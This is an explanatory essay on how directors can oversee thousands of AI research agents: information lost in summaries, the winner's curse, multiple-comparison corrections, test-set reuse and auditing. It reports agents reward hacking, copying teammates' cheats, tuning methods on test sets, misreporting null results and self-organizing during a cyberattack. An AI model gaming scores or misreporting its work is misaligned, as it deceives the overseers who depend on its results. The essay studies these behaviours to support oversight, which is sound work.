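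In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coding agent became the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and the power to change anybody's files. This brought the teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points short. When agents using Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, a similar arrangement with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command worked best.

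These were teams of nine to twelve agents, all Claude models, working on tasks with a built-in conflict. Clear responsibility seems valuable in larger hierarchies too, but a single safety lead for 10,000 agents would have too little attention to give, like the director. Splitting the job among many leads might bring back the original problem, with each assuming that another is watching the whole system.

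### When cheating spreads

Williamson's model describes losses between one layer and the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that behaviour can also spread between agents on the same layer. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label, "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

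When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. A director could easily write such a sentence without thinking much about it.

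Catching cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, since a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked better before a cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. Removing cheats from the record might work better, though Vaid did not test this.

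Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and no code carried an acceptance label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first round of copying, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

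These rates depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so choosing a particular developer is not a safe solution. The cheating also didn't always persist. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent that inherited only the notes of an agent exposed to a cheat was only slightly more likely to cheat than one that inherited notes from an unexposed agent (39% against 32%). Starting new agents regularly may therefore be an easy precaution.

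Errors that spread by copying are more dangerous to a director than the same number of unrelated errors. If 3,000 of 10,000 experiments are wrong for different reasons, their results will probably disagree, which warns the director that something is wrong. If all 3,000 copied the same trick, their results will tend to support one another.

Agents can also create their own chain of command. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another over six days, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Asaria and colleagues report that within days, one agent became a key assigner of tasks and the work split into separate streams, although nobody at OpenAI had designed this organization. They conclude that any large population of agents will organize itself if its designers don't do it first.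 One incident can't establish that, but it does show that agents may follow managers other than those a director appoints.

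## What summaries of many experiments keep and lose

A director who can't read 10,000 reports will read a summary of them. Most of the details it omits are ones nobody would miss, but it may also omit the one result that would have changed the director's mind.

### Different results, same summary

Suppose agents test one change to a training method in 2,000 experiments, each on a different small model or dataset. In 1,997 of them, the change raises the model's test score by half a point. In the other three, it lowers the score by 40 points, which makes the model useless. The average change is

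(1,997 × 0.5 − 3 × 40) / 2,000 ≈ 0.44 points,

so an accurate one-line summary would report a small average gain. The same line would be just as accurate if every experiment had gained 0.44 points and nothing had gone wrong anywhere.

Adding statistics helps less than one might expect. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much results vary, is about 1.57 points. It would be about the same if half the experiments gained 2.0 points and the other half lost 1.1, a mixed result with no disasters. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain, about 0.37 to 0.51 points, looks even more reassuring, but it gives no information about the worst cases.

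Many different sets of results can produce the same summary, so someone who has only the summary can't tell which set is the real one. Even a summary that reports three failures in 2,000 experiments leaves about 1.33 billion possible combinations of failed runs. Listing the three run numbers takes one more line and identifies exactly which runs failed.

A theorem from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, makes the point general. Let *X* be the full results, *Y* the summary, and *Z* anything that someone later makes from the summary alone, such as a shorter summary or a recommendation. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Then

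*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

No analysis of the summary can add information about the results, however capable the reader is. A director could give the 0.44-point average to the best AI model in the world and still not learn about the three failures. The model's output might include a warning that changes of this kind sometimes fail badly, but that warning would be based on other experiments.

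The theorem applies only when *Z* depends on the results solely through the summary, so it doesn't apply to anyone who opens the original logs. It also counts all information about the results, most of which no director wants, but a summary can keep everything relevant to a particular question. If the experiments are independent and each has the same chance of failing, the number of failures gives as much information about that chance as the full list of outcomes. Statisticians call such a number a *sufficient statistic*. But a director who later wants to know which experiments failed, or why, can't learn that from the number.

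### A ten-thousandth of a page

In the hierarchy of 10,000 agents with a span of ten, three layers of managers turn 10,000 reports into ten, and one more agent can merge those into a single page. If all reports have the same length, each of the four steps keeps a tenth of the text, and the average experiment gets

(1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

of the final page. On a page of 500 words, that is a twentieth of a word.

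Sensible managers will drop routine results to make room for interesting ones rather than divide the space equally. A severe failure will reach the director only if the agents at all four steps keep it. If each keeps it 80% of the time, it has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of reaching the director. With three failures in separate branches of the hierarchy, the chance that at least one gets through is about 79% if the branches choose independently. If agents in different branches run on the same model and tend to drop the same kinds of result, the chance falls back towards 41%.

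Dividing up the reports can also hide a pattern, even before anyone leaves out a result. Suppose the three failures in the example have the same cause. If each first-layer manager receives ten experiments, the chance that any manager receives more than one of the failures is just over 1%. Almost certainly, three different managers will each see one strange result among nine normal ones, and each could reasonably attribute it to a bug. Someone who saw all three together would be much more likely to look for a common cause.

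### Conclusions without the evidence

Findings lose detail as they move up an organization, and they also tend to look more certain. James March and Herbert Simon called this *uncertainty absorption* in their book *Organizations* (1958). It happens when somebody draws conclusions from evidence and passes on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipient then has little basis for judging the conclusions and has to trust the sender. The people who summarize therefore gain a lot of influence over decisions that formally belong to somebody else.

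Suppose an agent reports that a change gained half a point in two runs out of three and that the gain may be noise. Its manager reports only the half-point gain, and the next manager adds the change to a list of improvements. Neither manager has written anything plainly false, but the director who reads the list can't tell that the improvement is uncertain. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since people usually ask experts for a conclusion.

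A piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch in January 2003. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and briefed managers with slides. The engineers were worried about the uncertainties, but the managers focused on the general conclusion. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

The blog post *PowerPoint* quotes the accident board's finding that "key explanations and supporting information are filtered out" as information moves up a hierarchy. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read one of the slides without realizing it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It also criticized the slide's vague use of the word "significant". During the investigation, NASA officials repeatedly gave the board similar slides in place of technical reports.

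Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of data, took the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's criticism as support for the view that "serious analysis requires serious tools" (Tufte 2003, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*). This view may put too much weight on the slides, although better documents would surely have helped. The board also found that NASA had tolerated foam strikes for years without enough engineering justification, and that its safety staff had not spoken up. Managers who already regarded foam as harmless might have read a full technical report the same way.

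The slides also circulated among people who had not heard the engineers explain them at the briefing. People nearly always read agents' reports this way, without hearing the agent explain them. A director has the advantage of being able to reload an agent's saved record and question the agent, but first needs a reason to pick that agent out of 10,000.

### Measured faults in AI summaries

AI models can also introduce errors when they summarize. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to check for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A summary can broaden a conclusion by leaving out a detail that limits it. For example, "the drug helped the adults in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients".

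Most of the models overgeneralized even when the instructions asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. If each of four successive summaries carried a 26% risk, the low end of that range, a finding would keep its original limits only about 30% of the time.

These models are old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so better models may not have solved the problem. Agents' reports may also be harder to summarize faithfully than scientific papers. A paper usually states who or what the researchers studied, whereas an agent may never mention that it tested a change only on English text. Even a good summary can't correct a bad report, such as those in a study of 936 agents where agents misreported null results (experiments that found no effect).

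Even a correct report can leave out choices that affected the result. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* describes a test in which 30 agents each planned a new analysis of the same published study of gene activity in a bacterium. Ten agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, ten on GPT-6 Astra and ten on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each plan involved eight decisions, such as which reference genome to use. The agents produced 18 different plans, and 29 of the 30 differed from the published analysis. Even on the five decisions that could change the results, the agents chose 11 different combinations.

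Most of the plans were never carried out, so how much their results would have differed is largely unknown. But a director who reads that "the analysis found 40 affected genes" cannot tell that another agent, with the same data and an equally reasonable plan, might have found 25 or 60 (these numbers are invented). To preserve this information, a summary would have to include the decisions as well as the result, or report how the result changes under other plans.

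### From 1,947 genes to a few leads

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research published a project that depended almost entirely on condensing results. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the project as a way to help scientists find promising research leads. The data came from an existing atlas of the mouse brain. To build it, researchers disabled 1,947 disease-associated genes and measured the effects on gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026, *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*).

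EconoTimes reports in *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) that 1,946 agents analyzed the data in 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that one person would need months to a year, based on assumed rather than measured reading times. Each agent took one disabled gene, examined how the cells had responded, searched the scientific literature and proposed an explanation. Antipov (2026) explains in *Тысячи ИИ-агентов OpenAI за 32 минуты перелопатили данные миллионов клеток мозга* that software then combined the reports into a map on which scientists can compare genes, cell responses and possible mechanisms.

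One lead concerns *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, two genes that help to regulate cell growth. Disabling either gene had similar effects in several groups of neurons. But in the cerebellum, the loss of *Tsc2* changed the activity of dozens of genes involved in signalling between nerve cells, while the loss of *Tsc1* didn't cause such a strong response. This difference is interesting because people with tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease, have cerebellar problems more often when the mutation is in *TSC2*. An agent that had seen only one of the two genes couldn't have noticed the difference, and a single average effect per gene would have hidden it. It was visible because the combined map included both genes and kept the responses of individual cell types.

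Another lead came from *Dctn1*, a gene that helps move material inside neurons. When researchers disabled it, cells increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The proposed explanation, which nobody has confirmed, is that neurons make more cholesterol when they can't distribute it properly, and that this might contribute to neurodegeneration. The researchers suggest checking whether cholesterol is distributed differently in neurons without *Dctn1*, and whether restoring the normal distribution protects them. A lead this short is useful because a scientist can read it in a minute and know what to test next.

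Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one from the many-agent system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the many-agent report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single-agent report in 10, with five ties. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) lists novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence among the criteria, and notes that a preference doesn't measure accuracy. With the largest workload, the many agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. This shows that the many agents searched much more broadly, but not that the additional sources were relevant.

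The test also measures omissions poorly. Experts who compare two reports can judge what is in them, but they will not learn from either one about a striking cell response that both agents overlooked. To find out what is missing, researchers would have to analyse the cell data for some of the genes themselves, without seeing the agents' reports, and then check how many of their findings the reports included. That number would be more useful to a director than the 75% preference.

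The omissions need not be permanent. *OpenAI usa milhares de agentes de IA para analisar cérebro de camundongos* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that the combined map, called the Reasoning Atlas, is on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and files. Other scientists can analyse it there and look up genes that didn't make the headlines.

### What a summary can preserve

A summary can reliably include the answers to questions chosen in advance. For the 2,000 experiments above, the director might ask how many runs lost more than five points, how large the worst loss was, and which run it came from. One line is enough to report that three runs lost more than five points and that the worst lost 40, along with that run's number.

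Counts and worst results can stay exact through any number of management layers. If ten managers each count the failed runs below them, the sum of their counts is the exact total, and the worst of their ten worst results is the worst overall. Averages can also be combined exactly if managers report how many runs each average covers. Medians can't be combined this way, because the medians of ten groups aren't enough to work out the median of the whole, and a phrase like "mostly successful" is even harder to combine. Software can compute many of these figures directly from the raw records, so agents don't need to pass them on.

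Summaries should always include the number of failed and discarded runs. Twelve successful runs are impressive out of 12 but much less so out of 400. A ranking that shows only the top scores can mislead for the same reason. Each run should be counted from the moment it starts. Otherwise, an agent can decide afterward that a disappointing run was only a test and leave it out.

A summary can also preserve uncertainty, but only if it specifies what is uncertain. The narrow confidence interval in the example was accurate but would still have misled a director worried about rare failures. A simple precaution is to put limits such as "tested only on English text" in a separate field that managers have to copy word for word. Software can count how many experiments share a limit, so that the director sees that 1,400 of the 2,000 runs used only English text.

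Fixed questions miss whatever nobody thought to ask. Anthropic's agents found their new enzyme system because one of them looked at raw DNA and noticed a row of repeats. A form written before the search would probably have had no field for that. Agentic discovery systems can reduce this problem by describing the data before anyone interprets them. In *Agentic Discovery Transfer Enables Cross-Cancer Discovery at Scale*, one agent only inspects a dataset and lists its contents, including every column with its type, distribution and sample values. The list is meant to give later decisions a complete view of the data, but a distribution with a few sample values is itself a summary and could miss three bad entries among 2,000. The list still keeps the first agent's opinions from determining what the others see.

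Links to the raw files are the only real way around the data-processing inequality, because they lead back to *X*. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. Such a record would also help show when an agent had changed its hypothesis to fit the result. Links take almost no space to store, but following them takes time, and 10,000 links are of little use to a director who doesn't know which to open. They work best alongside the counts. In the example, the count shows the director that there were three severe failures, the run numbers identify them, and at an hour each the director can examine all three in a morning.

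### Keeping evidence apart from conclusions

Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, built several of these ideas into a system in which agents improve a language model through training experiments. Worker agents run the experiments, Reviewer agents check the findings, and a Main Agent decides what to investigate next without running anything itself.

The system keeps evidence and conclusions separate. Evidence goes into a shared record that agents can add to but not delete from. For each experiment, the record contains the model the Worker started with, the data and settings it used, the model it produced and the results. It also links each experiment to the earlier ones it built on. A separate graph controls which summaries and reports pass from one agent to another. When a Worker finishes, it sends the Main Agent a short summary with references to the supporting experiments.

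A Reviewer receives a question, such as whether two Workers' findings agree, and retrieves the evidence directly from the record, so it can still find a failed comparison that a Worker's summary omits. Besides the findings that held up, the Reviewer's report has to cover unresolved uncertainties, results that got worse and comparisons that nobody made, all of which uncertainty absorption tends to remove.

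Du and colleagues compared the system with five others that ran on the same AI model, Kimi K3. Its agents trained a small model to an average score of 54.5 across seven tests, compared with 46.5 for the best of the others and 66.5 for a version that human developers had trained. None of the experiments its agents submitted contained reward hacking, by the researchers' definition. This is encouraging, but the system also restricts what agents can do, for example by preventing them from changing the evaluation code. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from separating evidence from conclusions. It also didn't measure whether the Reviewers' reports were accurate.

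A human director could take the Main Agent's place, reading short reports with the right to open any record behind them. The status of each experiment, "accepted" or "flagged", would need care, because in Vaid's experiments an "accepted" label on a cheat led nearly every agent that saw it to cheat as well. A wrong label in a record that everyone trusts could do far more damage than a wrong sentence in one agent's report.

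## Why the best results of a large search mislead

A summary of 10,000 experiments will almost certainly include the best results, because finding them is usually the point of the search. But an experiment can reach the top of a ranking without having tested a good idea, because the run was lucky or the agent cheated. The larger the search, the better the top result will look, even if every idea tested was useless.

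### How lucky the winner is

If an agent trains the same model twice with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, the two scores will differ slightly. Suppose these differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and the agents are testing changes that have no effect. In a single run, a change is then as likely to look harmful as helpful. But the best of 100 runs will, on average, look 2.5 points better than the unchanged model, the best of 1,000 will look 3.2 points better, and the best of 10,000 will look 3.9 points better.

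In most searches, some changes do help. If the real effects are also normal around zero, with standard deviation *s*, and the noise has standard deviation *e*, then the part of the winner's lead that is real is on average

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

With real effects of half a point and noise of one point, only a fifth of the winner's apparent gain is real, and the rest is luck. The winner of 100 runs will appear to gain 2.8 points but really gain about 0.6, while the winner of 10,000 runs will appear to gain 4.3 points but really gain about 0.9. The larger search does find a better change, but the real improvement is much smaller than it appears.

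Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. When one model started from instructions that were already good, the apparent gains with 16 test questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the 600 other questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

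The winner's curse can be mild. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares, on 58 datasets, the best test score in a search with the test score of the model that would have been picked without looking at test scores. The difference grew from 0.11 accuracy points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of what a standard theoretical bound allows. The size of the problem depends mostly on how large the test's noise is relative to the real differences between candidates, and a director can ask for both figures.

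A director can also compare a reported gain with the gain that luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) makes this comparison for software that searches for better instructions. One search reported a gain of 1.3 points from nine candidates, which did not deserve attention because the best of nine useless candidates would typically have gained 2.6. Another search reported a gain of 6.0 points from three candidates. This result did deserve attention, because luck would typically have given 1.9 points and a gain of 4.4 points remained on fresh test questions.

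These calculations assume that the score of the unchanged model is accurate. If 10,000 experiments test useless changes against the same baseline run, and that run scored one point too low by chance, the changes will appear to improve the score by one point on average. Averaging 50 baseline runs instead of using one adds very little compute to a search of this size and nearly removes the problem.

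### Ten thousand tests at the 5% level

A result's *p-value* is the probability that a useless change would produce a result at least as good. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. This rule works tolerably well for one experiment, but not for thousands.

Suppose agents test 10,000 changes, of which 100 help. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its *power*) and a 5% chance of flagging a useless change. On average, the tests will find 80 of the useful changes and flag 495 of the 9,900 useless ones. Only 14% of these 575 apparent discoveries are real, even if every agent does its work perfectly and reports it honestly.

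The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 tests a result needs a p-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole search below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. With a limit of 10%, software ranks the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.00001, the second with 0.00002, and so on. It then accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

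Both corrections discard real discoveries. The table shows roughly what would happen in the example if the tests were independent and could detect only improvements, and if all 100 real effects were the same size.

| Rule | Real effects found, out of 100 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 80 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% limit | 13 | 1.4 |
| Bonferroni, 5% limit | 3 | 0.05 |

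Finding 80 of the real effects with the Bonferroni correction would take about 4.5 times as much data per experiment. The correction is probably too strict for a director who only wants leads to follow up, and Benjamini–Hochberg is a better choice. Bonferroni makes more sense when a single false result would do serious damage, for example if it was used directly to train the next model.

A correction for multiple comparisons can also show that a ranking is less informative than it seems. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examined a contest on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the most accurate prediction model. It compared the winner with each of the next nine entries on separate data. After a Bonferroni correction, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the winner. A director who picked the top entry over the fifth would have been choosing more or less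 at random.

### How a test set wears out

Standard corrections work if the researcher fixes the list of tests in advance, but an agent usually looks at its last score before deciding what to try next. Each score contains a little information about the particular questions in the test set, and over many rounds the agent can end up with a method that suits only those questions.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that a search can produce a misleading result even when the data contain nothing to find. The experiment used 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no method could truly predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. Half of the data was for training, and the other half, 10,000 examples, was the *holdout*, which researchers set aside to check their results. A simulated analyst kept only the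 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into one model. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. Even with a holdout this large, using it both to choose variables and to test the model was enough to inflate the measured accuracy.

Blum and Hardt calculated how quickly repeated submissions can inflate a test score. If somebody submits *k* sets of random answers, the best set will beat chance by an amount that grows only with the square root of log *k*. But if they take a majority vote of all the sets that scored above half, the excess grows with the square root of *k*. On a test with 4,000 questions, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 53% and the combined answers about 61%, though both would score 50% on new questions.

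An agent can produce misleading results without intending to. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. The agent could see how well each method worked on six models, while the researchers kept a seventh hidden. Over 34 methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the hidden model rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.00. A director who saw only the results on the six models would have thought the problem was solved.

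Some methods can make a test set last longer. In Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, the server releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so the agent can't build on small gains that come from luck. Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*. If a result is about the same on the training data and the holdout, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. Both methods make small improvements harder to see, which is a drawback in AI development, where many useful gains are small.

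Reusing a test set doesn't always do much harm. In the Kaggle contest, 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions with little sign of overfitting. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that the benefit of picking a lucky seed vanished in datasets with 5,000 rows or more. Roth also reports that every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, than on the old one, and blames years of reuse. But the researchers who built the new set thought slightly harder pictures were the main cause, because models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. Still, human teams submit only a few entries a day and eventually lose interest, while ten thousand agents could submit enough in an afternoon to make a test set's scores unreliable.

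### What particle physicists do

Particle physicists have dealt with this problem for decades. At the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle may show up as a bump in a graph of collisions at different masses. A chance bump is unlikely at any particular mass but much more likely somewhere on the graph. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. They report a local significance for the bump itself and a global significance that allows for everywhere else they would have noticed one.

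In December 2015, ATLAS reported a bump in its data with a local significance of 3.6 standard deviations (*sigma*). Correcting for the many places a bump could have appeared reduced this to about 2 sigma. CMS saw a weaker bump at about the same mass, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible particle. By August 2016, both collaborations had far more data, and the bump had disappeared. A director's ranking of experiments needs the same correction. A single planned test has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of reaching 3.9 sigma or more by luck. Among 10,000 useless experiments, the chance of at least one such result is about 38%.

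By convention, physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma, a threshold that luck alone reaches in about one test in 3.5 million. This is strict enough that a false discovery remains unlikely even across many tests. In 10,000 experiments with no real effect to find, the chance that any would reach five sigma is only about one in 350.

Physicists also use *blinded analysis*, as the CMS team did when it hid its decisive data until reviewers had approved the methods. If they can't see the result, they can't adjust the analysis, even unconsciously, to get the answer they hope for. This is easier to arrange with agents than with people. An organization can keep the final test data on a server that the agents can't reach, have them submit a finished method, and return one score. The agents lose the feedback that lets them work quickly, so they need a separate test set for everyday work.

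Safeguards against lucky results don't protect against a faulty measurement. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six sigma. That made the result extremely unlikely to be luck, but it was wrong, mainly because of a loose fibre-optic cable.

### Cheating at the top of the ranking

Reward hacking, or cheating to raise a score, can produce the same high score every time, so repeating a run may not expose it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it happens by running 17 language models once on each of 38 tasks. The instructions set a target score and neither encouraged nor forbade cheating. The models cheated in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of sessions on narrow ones, such as making a program faster.

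Every model cheated on at least three tasks, and the choice of task affected the cheating rate much more than the choice of model did. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index did not clearly cheat less. The researchers had chosen tasks with weaknesses in their scoring, so the rates in well-designed research may be lower. But the tenfold difference is a problem for directors, because open-ended research is the work they would most like to delegate.

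Even a low rate can fill the top of a ranking. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs pass some difficult threshold fairly and another 3% pass by hacking. The director will see 400 successes, and 300 of them, three out of four, will be false. More generally, if a fraction *f* of runs pass fairly and a fraction *h* pass by hacking, the false share of the successes is

*h* / (*f* + *h*).

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of lucky successes, but it can increase the share of successes that come from hacking. If only 0.1% of runs can pass a harder threshold fairly and the same 3% can still hack it, 97% of the successes will be false. The director therefore needs an estimate of *h*, which could come from auditing a random sample of the successes.

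### What happened to a score of 97%

Anthropic's weak-to-strong supervision project is one of the few cases where researchers have put a top score through stricter tests. Nine agents worked for five days on teaching a small model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, with only an even smaller model's answers to teach it from. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23%.

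In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods on the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation of models. A submission limit would have prevented this only if it were as strict as around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work, because agents rationed their submissions under looser limits. The researchers had predicted none of the agents' hacks, and they disqualified the hacked entries they detected.

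Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested the two best methods on mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best closed 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The 94% is good evidence that the best method did not win only because of a lucky random seed, since luck on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. The coding results suggest that some of what the agents found was specific to the data they had worked with.

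The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had closed 78% of the gap, so the failure is weaker evidence against the method that closed 97% than it first appears. The researchers also suspect that a better way of drawing out the larger model's judgements might have worked. So far, the project has not demonstrated a benefit for large models, despite its high score on small ones.

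### Repeating results on fresh data

Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. This is the best general remedy, and in a large search it can take relatively few extra experiments because only the apparent successes need a second test. In the example with 10,000 changes, repeating the 575 positive results on fresh data, again at the 5% level with 80% power, would leave 64 real effects and 25 false ones. A third round would leave 51 real effects and about one false one. The two extra rounds take 664 experiments, less than 7% of the original search, and leave about four times as many real effects as Benjamini–Hochberg found with a similar number of false positives. However, the three rounds together miss about half of the useful changes.

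Rerunning an experiment with a new seed is easier than finding new data, but it doesn't help if the test set has been overused. One rerun may also be too few. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared models trained with settings chosen by a selection rule to models trained with the usual settings, using five seeds for each. In 10 of 12 tasks, whether the chosen settings did better depended on the seed.

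*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that accepts a large improvement at once, but accepts one smaller than two standard deviations of the noise only if a second run also beats the current best. This is a sensible way to save computing, but it is quite lenient. If the current best score is accurate, about 26% of changes that make no difference would still be accepted, compared with 50% without the second run. The real figure is probably lower, because the current best score is usually partly due to luck and so is harder to beat. This also makes real improvements more likely to be rejected.

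Fresh data can expose cheating as well as luck. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues allowed agents to cheat and confirmed 505 successful hacks. Rerunning the submissions on data the agents hadn't seen and checking for altered files caught 467 of the hacks. If the same rate applied to the 300 false successes in the earlier example, about 23 would go undetected alongside the 100 fair ones, and the false share would fall from 75% to about 19%.

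A small fresh test is enough to correct the average exaggeration but not to judge a single result. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions used a tenth of the search budget. This removed the exaggeration on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. Measuring a gain of a few points would have taken a few hundred questions. Somebody has to write or collect those questions, and they start to lose their value as a fresh test as soon as agents can see the scores.

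Replication adds proportionally more computing to a small search. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a search at Nokia Bell Labs in which an agent ran 17 experiments in about a week of computing on one graphics processor, or roughly ten hours each. Repeating the best five experiments five times each would take about 250 hours, longer than the search itself. Tests on large models are expensive however big the search was. If one such test costs as much as 1,000 small experiments, testing ten of the winners at full scale would cost as much as a search of 10,000 small experiments.

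## What auditing a sample of experiments can detect

Retesting the winners on fresh data leaves thousands of other experiments unexamined. Many of them still matter, because agents use ordinary results, including failures, to decide what to try next. A director can estimate how many of these results are sound by having people audit a random sample. How much the audit reveals depends mainly on how common the faults are.

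### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose a fraction *p* of the experiments are faulty and reviewers pick *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of experiments are faulty, 60 audits have a 45% chance of finding a fault, and it takes 299 audits to raise the chance to 95%.

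The same formula helps when reviewers find nothing. By the *rule of three*, if *n* audits find no faults, the director can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean audits the limit is 1%, which still allows for 100 faulty experiments in every 10,000. Regulators require drug companies to use this rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and the same question applies to audits of experiments.

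The size of the search hardly affects these figures. Auditing 299 experiments detects a 1% fault rate about as reliably among ten million experiments as among 10,000, which makes sampling attractive for very large searches. But a director may worry about a few faulty runs rather than a percentage. A 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run takes about 2,590 audits if exactly 10 of 10,000 experiments are faulty, and 9,500 if only one is.

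Auditors also miss some faults. If they spot a fraction *d* of the faults in the runs they audit, *dp* replaces *p* in the formula. With auditors who spot 60%, the director needs 498 audits instead of 299, and a single faulty run has a 40% chance of going undetected even if they audit all 10,000. That 60% may be optimistic, since Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors. At 30%, the director would need 998 audits. In *ReproBridge* (2026), one AI auditor missed 8 of the 39 results that people had confirmed were invalid, and another missed 15.

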